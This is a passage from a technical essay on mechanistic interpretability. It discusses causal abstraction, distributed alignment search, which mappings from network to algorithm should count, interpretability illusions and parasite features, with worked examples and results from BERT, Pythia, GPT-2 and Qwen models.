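The table already covers the result of every other swap in this network, because the output depends only on p and q, and swapping either pair of units always leaves both at 0 or 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a larger network with three possible shapes in each of four positions, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of a base with one source. Swapping both relations at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. They provide code that checks the match.

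### Describing the network in other variables

Training rarely produces a network in which each variable has its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network without this separation. The network answers yes only if both of its inputs are 1. It adds the values of its two hidden units and answers yes if the sum is more than 1.8.

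| Inputs | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | no |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | no |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | no |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | yes |

We can test whether the first hidden unit stores the first input and the second stores the second by running the network on the base input 0, 1 and replacing the first unit's value with 0.60, its value on the input 1, 1. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1 and output yes. But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it outputs no.

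The hypothesis fails only because each input affects both units. If we plot the two activations against each other, the four states are the corners of a square tilted by 20 degrees. Each state's coordinates along the sides of the square are exactly the two inputs. We can rotate the state for 0, 1 into these coordinates, change the first coordinate from 0 to 1, and rotate the result back. The hidden units then hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs yes.

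The rotation is an example of a translation, which re-describes a model in new variables. The new description must correspond one to one with the old, so that no information is lost. A rotation involves several units at once, but a translation can also split one unit into several variables. For example, if a unit holds the number 345, we can treat its three digits as three variables. To set the tens digit to 9, we change the unit to 395, which preserves the other two digits. An ordinary intervention that fixed the whole unit would destroy the information in all three.

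Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some admissible translation. In other words, we may first choose better variables for the network and then drop, merge and group them. The definition relates two causal models, so we need a causal model of a brain or chip before we can apply the definition to it.

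The definition fits the notion of embodying a rule quite closely, since it doesn't require the network to store a statement of the algorithm.

Whether a network implements an algorithm depends a good deal on which translations between them are admissible. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the pairs task, with two intermediate variables. D1 holds whether the first pair matches. D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable holds whether the second pair matches, but D1 and D2 are equal exactly when it does, so the circuit can be translated into the one with three gates.

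The interventions become awkward, though, because to imitate holding B1 at 1, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it compares only A3 with A4. Translations still guarantee that we can intervene on two variables in either order with the same result. Many people would still deny that this circuit really uses the three-gate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count it as an implementation, since the translation lets someone control the circuit as the algorithm predicts, but they don't think that every true claim of implementation explains much. If any translation were allowed, almost every network that solves a task would implement almost every algorithm for it.

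### Searching for a rotation

In the example with two hidden units, we could read the right rotation off the weights. A trained network may have hundreds of units in a layer, and reading its weights usually doesn't reveal the right rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find one automatically. A researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Train the network on the task and then freeze its weights. Write the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model.
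2. Choose a layer of the network and the number of dimensions to assign to each of the algorithm's intermediate variables.
3. Pick a base input and a source input, swap one of the variables in the algorithm and record what the algorithm outputs.
4. Make the corresponding swap in the network by rotating the layer's activations on both inputs, copying the chosen dimensions from source to base and rotating the result back.
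5. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output after the swap moves towards the algorithm's output.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many inputs, then measure how often the two outputs agree.

The last step gives the interchange intervention accuracy. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the measure is ordinary task accuracy. The search changes only the rotation, so it can't teach the network new behaviour by altering its weights.

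*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then searches for where the network implements it. The search can show that none of the available rotations gives a good match between the network and the algorithm, but it won't identify a better algorithm.

The researcher also has to decide how many of a layer's dimensions each variable may occupy. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the remaining dimensions hold activity irrelevant to the algorithm. A swap leaves these dimensions as they were on the base input. In the original method, the researcher tries several numbers of dimensions to find the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead uses a mask that is learned along with the rotation. The mask is a list of numbers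 between 0 and 1 that determines how much of each rotated dimension comes from the source.

### The trained equality network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network that had learned the pairs task from examples. The network had three hidden layers, and each object was a list of random numbers instead of a single 0 or 1. The network made no mistakes, even on objects it hadn't seen in training. They then compared three algorithms that would all give the right answers. The first computes both relations before comparing them. The second computes only the first pair's relation as an intermediate step. The third passes on only the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the end.

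They also looked for groups of neurons that could play the same roles without a rotation. One method tried groups of neighbouring neurons and kept the best. The other started from the learned rotation and took the nearest assignment of variables to individual neurons. These were the best interchange intervention accuracies in the first hidden layer:

| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Best group of neighbouring neurons | Neurons nearest to the rotation |
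|---|---|---|---|
| both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| first relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Since the answer is always yes or no, a score of about 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rotation therefore revealed a match that neither method of grouping neurons found. These methods didn't try every grouping, though, and for the algorithm with both relations, the neurons nearest to the rotation beat the best neighbouring group. So the result doesn't prove that no grouping would work, but the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is large.

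The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons, with eight rotated dimensions for each relation. With two dimensions per relation the score was 0.97, and with one it was 0.88. The best score for the same algorithm was 0.67 in the second hidden layer and 0.53 in the third. Presumably the network had already begun to combine the two relations by the second layer, so they could no longer be swapped separately.

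The high score for the first relation alone is consistent with the score for both. An algorithm that computes both relations also computes the first, so dropping a variable from the fuller algorithm gives the simpler one. A network can implement several algorithms without contradiction when they describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the state for the first relation was just a record of the objects. They searched it for a smaller part that held the first object's identity, but the score was about 0.5. That state seems to store whether the two objects matched, but not which objects they were.

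These scores are limited because they are the best of three searches and come from the same examples that the searches used to fit the rotation. As a check, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks with random weights, which were no better than chance at the task. The search couldn't raise the interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They interpret these results as evidence that the method can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in accuracy is also a reason for caution with large layers, because a random network hasn't learned any algorithm for the task. Later work has found misleading matches in trained models too.

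### A perfect score with a different meaning

A second experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows that a perfect score can leave an important question open. They used BERT, a twelve-layer language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each example differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, because a taxi is a kind of car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "the people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments.

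The hypothesised algorithm computes the relation between the two words, checks whether the sentences contain a negation, and reverses the relation if they do. In the ninth layer, a rotation with 256 dimensions for each of the two variables, the relation and the presence of negation, reached an accuracy of 1.00. This appeared to show that the model had computed the relation and stored it there.

However, when Geiger, Wu and colleagues examined the state for the relation, they could split it into one part for each word, with accuracies of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the state was a "data structure" holding the two words, not an encoding of the relation between them. Copying both words from another example also copies their relation, so the swaps have the predicted effect even if the model hasn't compared the words yet.

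The definition of constructive abstraction allows this because we can merge all word pairs with the same relation into one value. The algorithm still correctly predicts what the swaps will do. But someone relying on the first score alone would be wrong about where the model compares the words, and would need the extra test that the researchers ran.

### Stricter and looser tests

Interchange intervention accuracy is also weaker than the equation it is meant to test, because it compares only the final outputs after an intervention, while the equation requires all the algorithm's variables to match. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik and his co-authors point out that if a network always gives the same output, an algorithm can get a perfect score whatever its steps, as long as it ends in that output. Chalmers's prime tester, which always outputs 0, could pass this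 way.

Another problem is that swapping one variable at a time can reveal little about what each part of a network does. For example, if the answer is the majority vote of five copies of a circuit, changing one copy never changes the answer. It is therefore better to swap several variables at once.

Erik and his co-authors compare this approach with two others. Causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research, makes only changes that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. In the handwritten equality network, for example, it could replace the state (1, 0) of the first two hidden units with (0, 1) from another input. Both states mean that the first pair differs, so the answer should stay the same. Causal scrubbing also treats each path from the input to the output as a separate branch, so a state can come from different inputs along different paths. This makes some of its tests more demanding,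 but the number of branches can grow exponentially. It compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

Locally consistent abstractions, which Erik proposed, test one step at a time. The researcher fits an explicit map from the network's states to the algorithm's values. Running a step in the network and then applying the map should give the same value as applying the map first and then running the step in the algorithm. This catches invented steps that don't affect the output, because the map has to account for every intermediate value. But it doesn't trace the effects of a change through to the final output.

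None of these three tests is the strictest, since each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits for adding two numbers and outputs the average of their results. Someone who has found only one circuit claims that it produces the answer. On the inputs 3 and 4, both circuits hold 7 and the output is 7, so a test that follows single steps on ordinary inputs may well accept the claim. An interchange intervention that copies 15 into the known circuit would reject it, because the claim implies an output of 15, but the other circuit still holds 7 and the network outputs 11.

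Causal scrubbing would reject this claim too, but it always accepts the hypothesis that every unit passes on everything it receives. Under that hypothesis, all the information in every unit matters, so no change should be harmless and there is nothing to test. The other two methods reject the hypothesis because the network does more than copy its input.

The best test depends partly on what the explanation is for. Erik doubts that the stricter tests are always better, because we know little about whether passing them helps an explanation hold on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who only wants to predict the adding network's answers to ordinary sums can ignore the second circuit, but an engineer who plans to edit the first circuit needs to account for it, because half of the old answer would remain in the output.

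## Which mappings from network to algorithm should count

Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation becomes much weaker as we allow more translations. A rotation is a fairly simple translation, but a translation can be any invertible map (one we can undo). A sufficiently flexible map can perform part of the algorithm's computation itself.

### A circuit that already has the answer

The circuit with variables D1 and D2, which Geiger and colleagues call M*, shows how a map can do this. D1 holds whether the first pair matches, and D2 holds the final answer. To translate M* into the three-gate circuit, we set B1 equal to D1 and let B2 be 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal.

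| State of M* (D1, D2) | Translated state (B1, B2) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the earlier swap, with the base 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0, copying B1 changed the three-gate circuit's output from 0 to 1. Copying D1 in M* doesn't change the output, because the output depends only on D2.

The same swap works with the translation. The base state (1, 0) translates to (1, 0), and the source state (0, 0) translates to (0, 1). Copying the first value from source to base gives (0, 0), which translates back to D1 = 0 and D2 = 1. The output is then 1, as the three-gate circuit predicts. But the translation, not M*, compared the two relations to get this answer, when it changed D2 from 0 to 1. In the three-gate circuit, gate C does that comparison.

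### Every algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a suitable map exists for almost any network. If we allow every invertible map within a layer, a network that meets five assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. Putnam's labels matched only a single run of a rock, whereas these maps also give the right results for interchange interventions. The assumptions are:

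1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs lead to different states in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each variable of the algorithm can have its own unit, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
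5. The network gives the correct answer to every input.

Most of these assumptions are fairly mild. The second can fail, because a unit that turns all negative sums into 0 may erase a difference between two inputs. But Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights, if the activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

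We can illustrate the proof with a network that adds three numbers and an algorithm that starts by adding the first two. The map for a layer takes each state that occurs on ordinary runs and gives it new coordinates, chosen so that any one of them identifies the whole state. This is possible because the states are countable and the real numbers are not. One coordinate then serves as the "partial sum". It has different values for the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 2, 2, 5, and a separate list records that both values count as 4.

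Suppose we copy this coordinate from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5. The result is a combination of coordinates that no ordinary run produces, so we are still free to decide which activations it stands for. We can work out from the coordinates that the algorithm would add 9 and 5 and output 14, so we pick an unused state of the layer that makes the rest of the network output 14 and let the combination stand for that state. A slight change to a state usually leaves the output the same, so uncountably many states lead to each output and we never run out of them. Repeating this for each layer completes the map.

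The network outputs 14 after the swap only because whoever built the map had already worked out that it should. They could equally have chosen states to match an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on other inputs.

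### Learning the maps

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to see what can be learned in practice. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best way to group them. The second is linear, like the rotations in distributed alignment search. The third is a reversible neural network, which can transform a layer's activations in complicated, nonlinear ways and be run backwards. They scored each map by its interchange intervention accuracy on examples they hadn't used to train it.

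They first trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the algorithms that compute one or both relations fitted much worse in the third layer, as in the original experiments. With a ten-layer reversible map, the same algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The poor linear scores had suggested that the later layers no longer keep the two relations separate. That may still be true, because a flexible map could separate them again, as the translation of M* does. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% in the first layer in the best of five runs.

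The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the reversible maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. They did less well on the two smallest models after training, possibly because late training had made it harder to extract the relevant information from the models' states.

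The largest model begins to solve the task at around training step 3,000. The results for its middle layer were:

| Map | Fit during training |
|---|---|
| reversible, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| reversible, 4 layers | similar, but with a clear dip at step 1,000 |
| reversible, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| linear | roughly follows the model's own accuracy and is close to perfect at the end |

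The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't satisfy the fifth assumption. They also don't implement the algorithm by the formal definition, because their ordinary outputs are wrong. Swapping a sentence's state with itself changes nothing, so an untrained model still gives its usual wrong answer, whichever map is used. A model can therefore score perfectly on swaps between different sentences and still fail the task, so researchers should report its ordinary accuracy alongside the swap score.

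All three kinds of map stayed near chance accuracy (50%) for the algorithm that passes on only the identity of the first object. When trained on 1,280,000 examples, the reversible map got no more than 55% of them right, but when trained on only 1,000, it fitted over 99% of them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity to fit the larger set. The hidden states did seem to contain the information, since no two of 1,280,000 inputs gave the same state. But some states were very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between states that agreed on both relations averaged 0.00033, compared with 0.015 for states that didn't.

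The maps for the language models also scored poorly when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that suitable maps were hard to find. This is fair for the first-object algorithm, but the maps for the other algorithms were nearly perfect on new examples of the kind they were trained on.

### Allowing only linear maps

The usual response is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. This rules out the translation of M*. If we plot the four states of M* as the corners of a square, the translation swaps two neighbouring corners and leaves the other two in place, which no linear map can do.

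There is also reason to expect networks to use linear codes. A unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer, so it can read a linear coordinate directly, while other codes may take several layers to decode. Neuroscientists similarly treat linearly decodable information as easy for other parts of the brain to read. In language models, researchers have used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But in most of this work, researchers looked only for linear representations, so their failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

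Smaller networks do provide a counterexample. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each sequence in an "onion" representation, in which each symbol has its own direction and the order of magnitude along that direction gives the symbol's position.

Suppose that a symbol adds 1 along its direction if it comes first, 0.1 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes third. The sequence B, A, B then gives 1.01 along the B direction and 0.1 along the A direction. To change only the third symbol, we would have to alter the last digit of 1.01. Replacing the whole value along the B direction would also affect the first symbol, and no rotation gives the third position a direction of its own. Someone who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that the network has no separate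 record of each position.

Other cases are harder to classify. One group found a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as evidence of non-linear encoding, whereas Geiger and colleagues count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. A rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, so a researcher can swap one day for another without a non-linear map.

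A linear restriction can also be too loose. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps yield spurious causal pathways, even though rotations fail on tasks that need more flexible maps. Sun and Toneva define a representation more strictly, requiring the maps to be linear and not to amplify the signal. They still note that two models can be aligned in more than one way.

In the Pythia results, the linear maps' scores rose with the model's own ability, which may seem to favour linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that these maps too had learned some of the task.

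### Simple maps and natural maps

Another option is to allow any map that is simple enough. Results from the largest Pythia model give this some support, since it needed a complex map before training but a map of only one or two layers afterwards. Presumably the trained model computes more of the algorithm itself, so the map has to compute less.

It is hard to say how simple a mapping must be. Researchers had the same problem with probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers instead of finding information that the network uses. They tried controlling for a probe's capacity to memorise, measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved.

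Preferring simple maps may also lead us to choose the wrong ones. The translation of M* needs only one comparison, while decoding an onion representation means separating several orders of magnitude. A complexity limit strict enough to exclude the translation of M* would probably exclude the onion decoder too, even though the onion code seems to be how the network stores its sequence. Trying the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network may be more useful than setting a fixed limit. If the map does equally well there, its score is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

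One could also require maps to be natural. Individual neurons are the most obvious natural parts of a network, but they are often the wrong variables because training tends to spread information over many of them. Rotations allow variables that combine many neurons, but anyone who counts rotations as natural needs to explain why other invertible maps are not.

### Fixing what the states represent

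Some philosophers, including Shagrir, would narrow the choice of mappings by appealing to what a system's states represent. If we could establish what the states represent independently of the mapping, we could reject any mapping that gave them the wrong content.

Harding's conditions for representation show the appeal of this idea and its difficulty. In M*, the values of D1 and D2 together carry information about whether the second pair matches, but no later part of the circuit checks whether D1 and D2 are equal, so M* doesn't seem to use that information. On this reading, M* doesn't represent the second relation, so we can deny that it implements the three-gate algorithm.

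Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, are more permissive. They point out that the complicated operation corresponding to a change in one of the three-gate variables has the expected effect on the output of M*. They can therefore say that M* represents the relation indirectly, although an operation on the circuit, rather than one of its states, then carries the content. Whether M* uses the information then depends on which operations we allow, but the appeal to representation was meant to settle which ones to allow.

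The best evidence of what an intermediate state represents is often its causal role, and we need a mapping to describe that role. Mistakes also make it harder to choose an algorithm. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of objects as matching. An algorithm with this exception written into it fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network's internal states contain no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this can be reasonable if the simpler algorithm predicts more, or if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error to correct.

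### Accepting all the mappings

Geiger and colleagues are as tolerant of every translation that satisfies their definition as they are of M*. Any such translation lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables, and an interventionist who cares only about control has no reason to require more.

They compare the theorem to a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Both results go from successful behaviour to an internal structure without restricting the mapping that reveals it. One can similarly read Sutter and colleagues' proof as a recipe for using any suitable algorithm to control a network.

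Geiger and colleagues think we are reluctant to say that M* uses the three-gate algorithm because we want an explanation, and a claim of implementation can be true without providing one. A mapping is more likely to help us predict what a system will do in new situations if it uses states the system itself works with. Which mappings do so may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

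This position is consistent, but it means that saying only that a network "implements" an algorithm tells us almost nothing about any network that meets the theorem's assumptions. To learn about a particular network, we would also need to know the mapping. The control can also add little, because building the map in the proof requires already knowing what the algorithm outputs after every swap, and anyone who knows that could get the same outputs by overwriting the network's last layer.

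A researcher can avoid much of this by stating the kind of map along with the result, for example "under a rotation of the first hidden layer". Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case. They suggest linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise a trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

### The wrong cause on a limited set of inputs

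Restricting the maps doesn't prevent every false match. A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives an example that needs no rotation or other change of variables. A model has two inputs. The first determines an intermediate unit, which determines the output, and the second has no effect on the output. We consider only the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two inputs are always equal.

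The proposed explanation is a chain of three variables, each of which copies the one before. We match the first variable to the second input, the middle one to the intermediate unit and the last one to the output. On both permitted inputs, each variable has the same value as the part of the network it is matched to. The chain also correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on the intermediate unit. For example, holding that unit at 1 on the input 0, 0 changes the output to 1. The explanation therefore passes, although it identifies the irrelevant input as the cause. On the input 1, 0, which is not permitted, the chain predicts an output of 0, but the model outputs 1.

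In the comments, one reader observes that any abstraction can fail on untested inputs, since one can always construct a model that behaves differently on them. The post's author agrees but thinks the example also shows that the explanation gets the mechanism wrong even on inputs where its predictions are right. Another reader suggests adding the condition that the two inputs are equal. The author replies that the predictions would then be correct, but the explanation still wouldn't explain the mechanism well.

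The account of the mechanism seems right, but the example depends on only changing the two inputs together. A researcher who tried the input 1, 0 would find the mistake immediately. Such mistakes are harder to find in ordinary text, where many features nearly always occur together. A researcher has to suspect that two of them might play different roles before writing sentences that separate them.

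## Interventions that work without revealing the mechanism

A swap can change a network's output exactly as an algorithm predicts and still act through a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Neither limiting the search to linear maps nor testing the map on new examples prevents this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way it can happen and calls it an interpretability illusion.

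### A working direction made from two idle ones

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. On an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. Their outgoing weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. The first unit carries the input but is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is 0. The second unit is dormant, because changing it would alter the output but it holds 0 on every input. Only the third unit passes the input on to the output.

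The values of the first two units are the coordinates of a point in a plane, which is (1, 0) on the input 1 and (5, 0) on the input 5. Along the diagonal direction, both units rise by the same amount, so a point's position along it depends only on the sum of its coordinates. That sum is 1 on the first input and 5 on the second. To copy this position from the run on 5 into the run on 1, we add 2 to each unit, which raises the sum to 5 and moves the point to (3, 2). The second unit now adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output, which changes from 1 to 5.

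| Copied from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| first unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| first and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| position along the diagonal | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| position at right angles to the diagonal | 3, −2, 1 | −3 |
| third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

Judged by the output, copying the diagonal works as well as copying the third unit. The diagonal gets its information from the disconnected unit and its effect on the output from the dormant one. But copying both units in full doesn't change the output. The diagonal adds 4 to the output and the perpendicular direction subtracts 4, so their effects normally cancel. Copying only one direction changes the output because the two effects no longer cancel.

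Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The model had to name the person receiving a gift, as Pythia did in the sentence about Juana and Kristi. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced by hand how it does this. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, record whether the giver was named first or second. They write this to the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output, and later heads read it. A block of ordinary units in layer 8, between the two groups of heads, seemed to contribute almost nothing. This block expands its input to 3,072 units and compresses the result to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the 3,072-unit space are disconnected from its output.

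Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction that carries the order of the names, once in this block and once in the residual stream. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name was removed by swapping activations along each direction. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
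|---|---|---|
| whole block in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole block's activations slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping them along just one direction removes almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappears when the part of the direction that cannot influence the block's output is removed. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect under the same test, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful to the model's computation.

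The illusion may also explain why a small change to one layer's weights can replace a fact in a language model even if that layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping the activation along a single direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Is it a fault to use inactive directions?

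In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". A layer's activations can vary with the input in directions that don't affect later layers. In the copying network, for example, the disconnected first unit varies as much as the third. A good explanation may therefore involve a direction that is partly disconnected.

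To show this, Wu and colleagues apply the test from the GPT-2 experiment to the third unit of the copying network, which is not supposed to be an illusion. The output depends only on twice the second unit plus the third, so only the part of a direction that points along (0, 2, 1) has any effect. For the third unit, that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, while swapping the unit itself gives 5, so the test counts the third unit as an illusion. By the same calculation, the diagonal reaches 2.6, which is better than the third unit. If we first stretch the remaining part of each direction to full length, both swaps give 5, so neither version of the test picks out the third unit.

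Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in such a small network. If the hidden units are rotated so that the diagonal becomes a unit, the network computes x − x + x, and either positive term can count as the copy of the input. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the block in layer 8 with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the block changed only 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, which they regard as a null result. They add that the measure of preference can change a lot without any change in behaviour. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has the rest, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several parts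 of a model often share a signal, so three parts that each removed half of the preference could change the answer together.

In a second experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction matches a dummy algorithm that always returns the answer from the other run. Such a direction would probably not work for other facts, and it doesn't explain how the model recalls them.

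The reply shows that a disconnected part doesn't prove an explanation false, but it doesn't show that the block in layer 8 normally passes information about the order of the names to the later heads. The block probably doesn't, since swapping all of it doesn't weaken the right answer.

### A part with more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study a more general version of this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if you split a state into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, as in the copying network.

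Distributed alignment search tends to find such parts because its usual training goal keeps rewarding larger effects. In a test with movie reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped one learned direction in a small Qwen language model's last state before its output. This moved the model's choice between "great" and "terrible" three times as far as replacing the review did. They then changed only the training goal, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the input. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect of swapping the learned directions close to that of replacing the input.

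Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept removed more of the preference for the right name (140.7%) than swapping the whole residual stream did (123.6%). The direction may still play a part in the model's ordinary computation, but a larger effect isn't by itself better evidence, since the search for the direction may have produced the difference.

The result also depends on which larger space the subspace is compared with. In the copying network, the diagonal has more effect than its plane, which reveals the problem. A comparison with the entire layer would not have revealed it, because swapping all three units also changes the output from 1 to 5.

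### When gender seems to control the verb

*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that doesn't require a dormant direction. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", but not in gender. Suppose a language model correctly makes verbs agree in number, and someone adds a unit that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The unit has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves as before.

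Let g be the value of this unit, and let n be the state's position along a direction that controls the verb. The verb is singular if n is below 0 and plural if n is above 0. "The man" gives g = −1 and n = −1, while "the woman" gives g = 1 and n = −1. A linear map can rewrite each state as g and n − g. This loses no information, because adding g to n − g recovers n. For "the man", the two values are −1 and 0. If we copy g from "the woman", they become 1 and 0. Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model now continues "the man" with a plural verb.

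The link between gender and number comes from the map, which subtracted g from n. A rotation is more constrained, because it must use the same direction to measure the difference between two states and to apply the change. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would move n only from −1 to 0, which is exactly on the border. But if the extra unit held −3 and 3 instead, the same rotation would move n to 2 and make the verb plural.

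*Parasite Features* calls the gender direction discriminative, because it separates the layer's states into two groups according to a feature of the input. The number direction is a steering direction, because moving a state far enough one way along it produces one kind of output and moving it far enough the other way produces the other. A parasite feature arises when an alignment map links a discriminative direction to a steering direction that is causally independent of it.

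Causal independence is hard to define in a network where almost everything is connected. *Parasite Features* offers two conditions that should generally be enough. First, the discriminative and steering directions must concern unrelated features of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, so that a competent model would process them separately. Second, moving a state along the discriminative direction must not shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output. The conditions aren't strictly necessary, since a model could also process two related features separately.

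The paper also proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever a layer has both kinds of direction and its states form groups that are tight enough and far enough apart. The proof assumes no causal relation between the two directions. Unlike the theorem on unrestricted maps, this one applies to the linear maps that many researchers regard as safe. Rotations can find parasite features too, though under stricter conditions.

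### Verbs and two-digit sums in trained models

Training may produce directions in a real language model that serve the same purpose as a deliberately added gender unit. To look for them, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole state, then applies a further linear map to only the first two coordinates. They trained this map on 400 pairs of sentences so that swaps would make Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, follow the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. On new sentences, the swaps shifted the model strongly towards the verb the rule predicts. Plain rotations had a weaker effect.

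The more flexible map outperformed a rotation in one of two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swaps multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 17 with the flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two did about equally well, at about 12 and 13.

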